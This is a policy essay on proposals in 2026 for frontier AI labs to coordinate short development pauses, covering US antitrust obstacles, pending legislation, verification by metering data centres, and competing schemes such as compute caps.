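On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. Co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, head of the company's research institute, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* reports that they wanted labs to be able to verify that rivals around the world had stopped. OpenAI had argued the day before that democratic governments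 must set the rules and that no single lab should decide the pace.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's expectation that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner", which is close to a conditional pledge. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions. Anthropic added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A shared calendar fixes the first two in advance, but somebody would still have to rule on whether a particular experiment broke the agreement.

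In July, frontier lab staff issued a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Within about a day, 1,224 employees had signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Chen, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. The statement asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development deliberately.

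The statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) that many signatories he had spoken to wanted to be able to pause later, rather than to pause now.

In September, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might be able to coordinate a voluntary pause or slowdown with other labs, though he admitted that rivals might refuse (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). On September 12, Amodei proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded favourably the same day.

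OpenAI's halt in September and Anthropic's delay in November were separate decisions, and no joint pause had followed by early December. The White House's main response was an accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes them as voluntary internal controls, audits and scrutiny by company boards, which the White House was considering making binding.

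The United States also took steps towards an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline and better audits would help labs that wanted to stop together, but neither would set how fast the labs develop AI. The government has not publicly produced the tools that the July signatories requested.

### When an agreement to stop breaks the law

Five state legislators who sponsored frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California called on the labs to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", negotiated jointly and open to outside verification (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). Federal antitrust law may forbid the labs from making such an agreement.

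Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement automatically, or "per se", without asking why the companies made them. One is an agreement between competitors to limit output, and Felstead argues that a court could see a joint pause as a promise by rivals to stop developing and releasing products.

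A good motive might not help even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which rests on the assumption that competition is good for people.

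An agreement between rival labs to pause research could raise antitrust problems even though it would not obviously limit output, since customers could keep using every existing model. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled by accepting a court order against such agreements. AI labs would be delaying a danger rather than a safety improvement, but they would also be rivals agreeing not to out-research one another.

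The risk depends heavily on the design. The versions below come from *Coordinated Pausing*, and the assessments of risk follow Felstead's.

| Version | How it would work on a calendar | US antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself under public pressure | Somebody publishes dates, and labs may follow them | Low, if there is no agreement |
| Developers agree among themselves | The labs sign a schedule | High; possibly illegal per se |
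| Each developer contracts separately with one auditor | The auditor sets the dates and checks each lab | Lower, but the promises still work together |
| The law requires it | A regulator sets the dates | Mostly gone |

Felstead points out that what makes a pause effective also proves that an agreement exists. Labs need commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating, and a plaintiff's lawyer would want to present each of them in court as evidence. The problem is clearest with a conditional pledge, because "we will stop if you do" is an offer to a competitor.

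Separate announcements are safer, but an agreement between labs doesn't become lawful just because it is public. Courts accept that rivals may independently do the same thing, but they can also infer an agreement from an invitation and the conduct that follows. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them for the same restrictions. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy, even without direct evidence that the distributors had agreed with one another.

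Subscribers are now making a similar argument about AI. On September 18, people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that Amodei's essay and the favourable replies formed an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions worth less. They also cite the July statement as an earlier stage of the coordination. They don't object to a lab slowing down alone or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation.

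The claim looks difficult to prove, since public support for an essay contains no dates, limits or penalties. If the labs signed a calendar of joint stops, the next plaintiffs would have much better evidence. Successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. If a court found that a joint stop had cost 20 million subscribers $1 each per month for a year, the labs would owe $720 million.

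Without a new law, the legally safest course would be for each lab to adopt a calendar of reflection periods for its own reasons and promise to keep it whatever its rivals did. But each lab would then have to give up the threat to resume work if others cheated, and that threat is what sustains cooperation in the repeated game. The lawful version of a joint stop is therefore the one labs are most likely to abandon under competitive pressure.

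Informal approval from federal officials would not remove the antitrust risk. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that claimed federal officials had known about and accepted their scheme to raise prices. That acceptance did not protect the companies because Congress had not authorised the scheme. The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to sue over a particular plan, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. Felstead wants new federal guidelines to explain when a safety pause qualifies for the rule of reason. He considers a statute the cleanest solution, since labs that obey a legal duty to stop are not conspiring.

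The companies have asked for more than that. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The administration's phrase implies that the companies want to keep competitors out. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, and a narrow one would be enough for a reflection period. It could cover an agreement on dates, permitted work and inspection, and exclude discussion of prices, customers or release plans.

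### What the proposed laws would require

Amodei's proposed legislation would require labs to assess the risks of every new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and the government could block both releases and internal training runs. Labs would also have to accept embedded evaluators and observe the 60-to-90-day waiting period. A qualified agency could stop models that reached certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

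Parekh (2026), in *AI*, observes that the powers to block training come close to a licence to train. An agency would use them in response to a particular model, so any pause would be triggered rather than scheduled. The waiting period recurs, but research continues through it. None of the five parts would stop all capability work on a set date, and Amodei wrote in his September essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

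The main proposals in Congress don't schedule such a stop either. By early December members had put forward three: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a reflection period, because it would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, which may be too late if progress is as fast as some forecasters expect.

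A recurring stop would be a fairly small addition to any of these. The regulator could publish the dates three years ahead for every lab above a certain size, and evaluators already working inside the labs could check that capability work had stopped. The law would need to use the definitions from the specimen commitment so that it also covered agents, contractors and rented chips.

A coordinated stop is unlikely soon. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes federal legislation as largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but President Trump could still veto what they pass. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants federal law to set minimum standards that states may exceed. Under such a law, California could in principle require the labs based there to pause development.

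### Labs outside the agreement

Under the example schedule, a lab outside the agreement that started six months behind and never stopped would need more than four and a half years to catch up. It might take longer in practice, because a lab that learns from the leaders' models and papers has less to copy while the leaders are stopped.

Competition with China is the usual reason for refusing to slow down, but it is a weaker objection to short stops than to long ones. Lifland points out that America's lead over China is far shorter than the many years of slowdown he wants. Stopping for a few weeks a year would use up the lead slowly enough for members to notice an outsider catching up. They could agree to suspend the stops if independent tests showed an outsider no more than 30 days behind them. This would protect members from being overtaken, but it would also end the stops just as the race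 became most dangerous.

Amodei would try to preserve the lead by restricting China's access to chips, and Mowshowitz names three bills he supports for that purpose: the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts. It would be better still if Chinese labs stopped on the same dates. Amodei's three-step plan includes coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible, but he stresses how hard it would be to verify that they complied.

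Nolan cites some experts who suggest a deal like those on nuclear weapons. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. That was workable partly because a missile silo doesn't change much between visits. A data centre can switch from serving customers to training a model within hours, so inspectors would have to be present, or have equipment in place, for the whole fortnight.

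Two governments that wanted their labs to stop together would first need a register of the large computing clusters in each country and of those their labs rent abroad. Then they would need a way to tell training from other uses without seeing the code. The simplest is to turn off the chips used for capability research. If a data centre normally draws 500 megawatts and half goes to that research, a sealed meter should show about 250 during the stop, without either government having to reveal anything about its models.

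This is a crude check, and it wastes chips that could have gone to safety research. A lab could also cheat by training on the half meant to serve customers, although customers might notice the slower service. The meter would not cover unregistered sites. Even so, an agreement that limited cheating to small or hidden clusters would be better than the present situation, in which neither side promises anything.

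### Would a different scheme be better?

Supporters of a full international pause think that joint two-week pauses would not address the main danger. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American labs would resume work as slowly as they could without losing the race. The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 goes further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. The Center for AI Safety reported that more than 50,000 people had signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates.

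People who hold this view also dislike soft language. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found the July statement decent by the standards of 2024 but evasive about the chance that AI will destroy civilisation. He compared the situation to a bridge that the authorities would close at once because engineers think it might well collapse.

A full pause has serious drawbacks, some of which its advocates acknowledge. The United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and people would wait longer for useful technology. If Soares is right about the danger, those drawbacks are worth accepting. Even then, a recurring two-week reflection period might help, because inspectors and labs could practise on a small agreement before relying on a large one.

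Some people prefer year-round limits on research computing to scheduled pauses. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that auditors check how labs divide their computing and enforce a minimum share for safety. Labs would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that share. Because competitors would read the results, a lab would have little reason to pass off capability research as safety work, so auditors would not have to judge whether each project qualified.

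The same rule would improve a joint stop. Labs could publish whatever they trained during the 14 days, except dangerous material. For slowing progress, a cap is probably better than a stop, since it avoids idle chips and the rush before each deadline. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps because thresholds reward a lab for making its models safer. Neither caps nor thresholds set aside time for review, so labs could reasonably combine either one with short shared stops.

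Other critics distrust the labs. The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that private agreements between powerful companies would make AI more dangerous because they would replace each company's own accountability. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

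There are good reasons to suspect that a joint pause could weaken competition. If every lab stops for the same 14 days, the leader can conduct a safety review without losing its lead, while the labs behind it give up time they might have used to catch up. Companies that meet regularly to discuss their research could also end up discussing prices or product launches.

The danger can be real even if labs have a selfish interest in stopping together, and the leading lab would be unlikely to support a scheme that made it lose its lead. But the labs' self-interest is a good reason to let a public body set the dates and to publish the rules. Small labs far from the frontier should be exempt, because their research adds little to the danger and a self-serving agreement would hurt them most.
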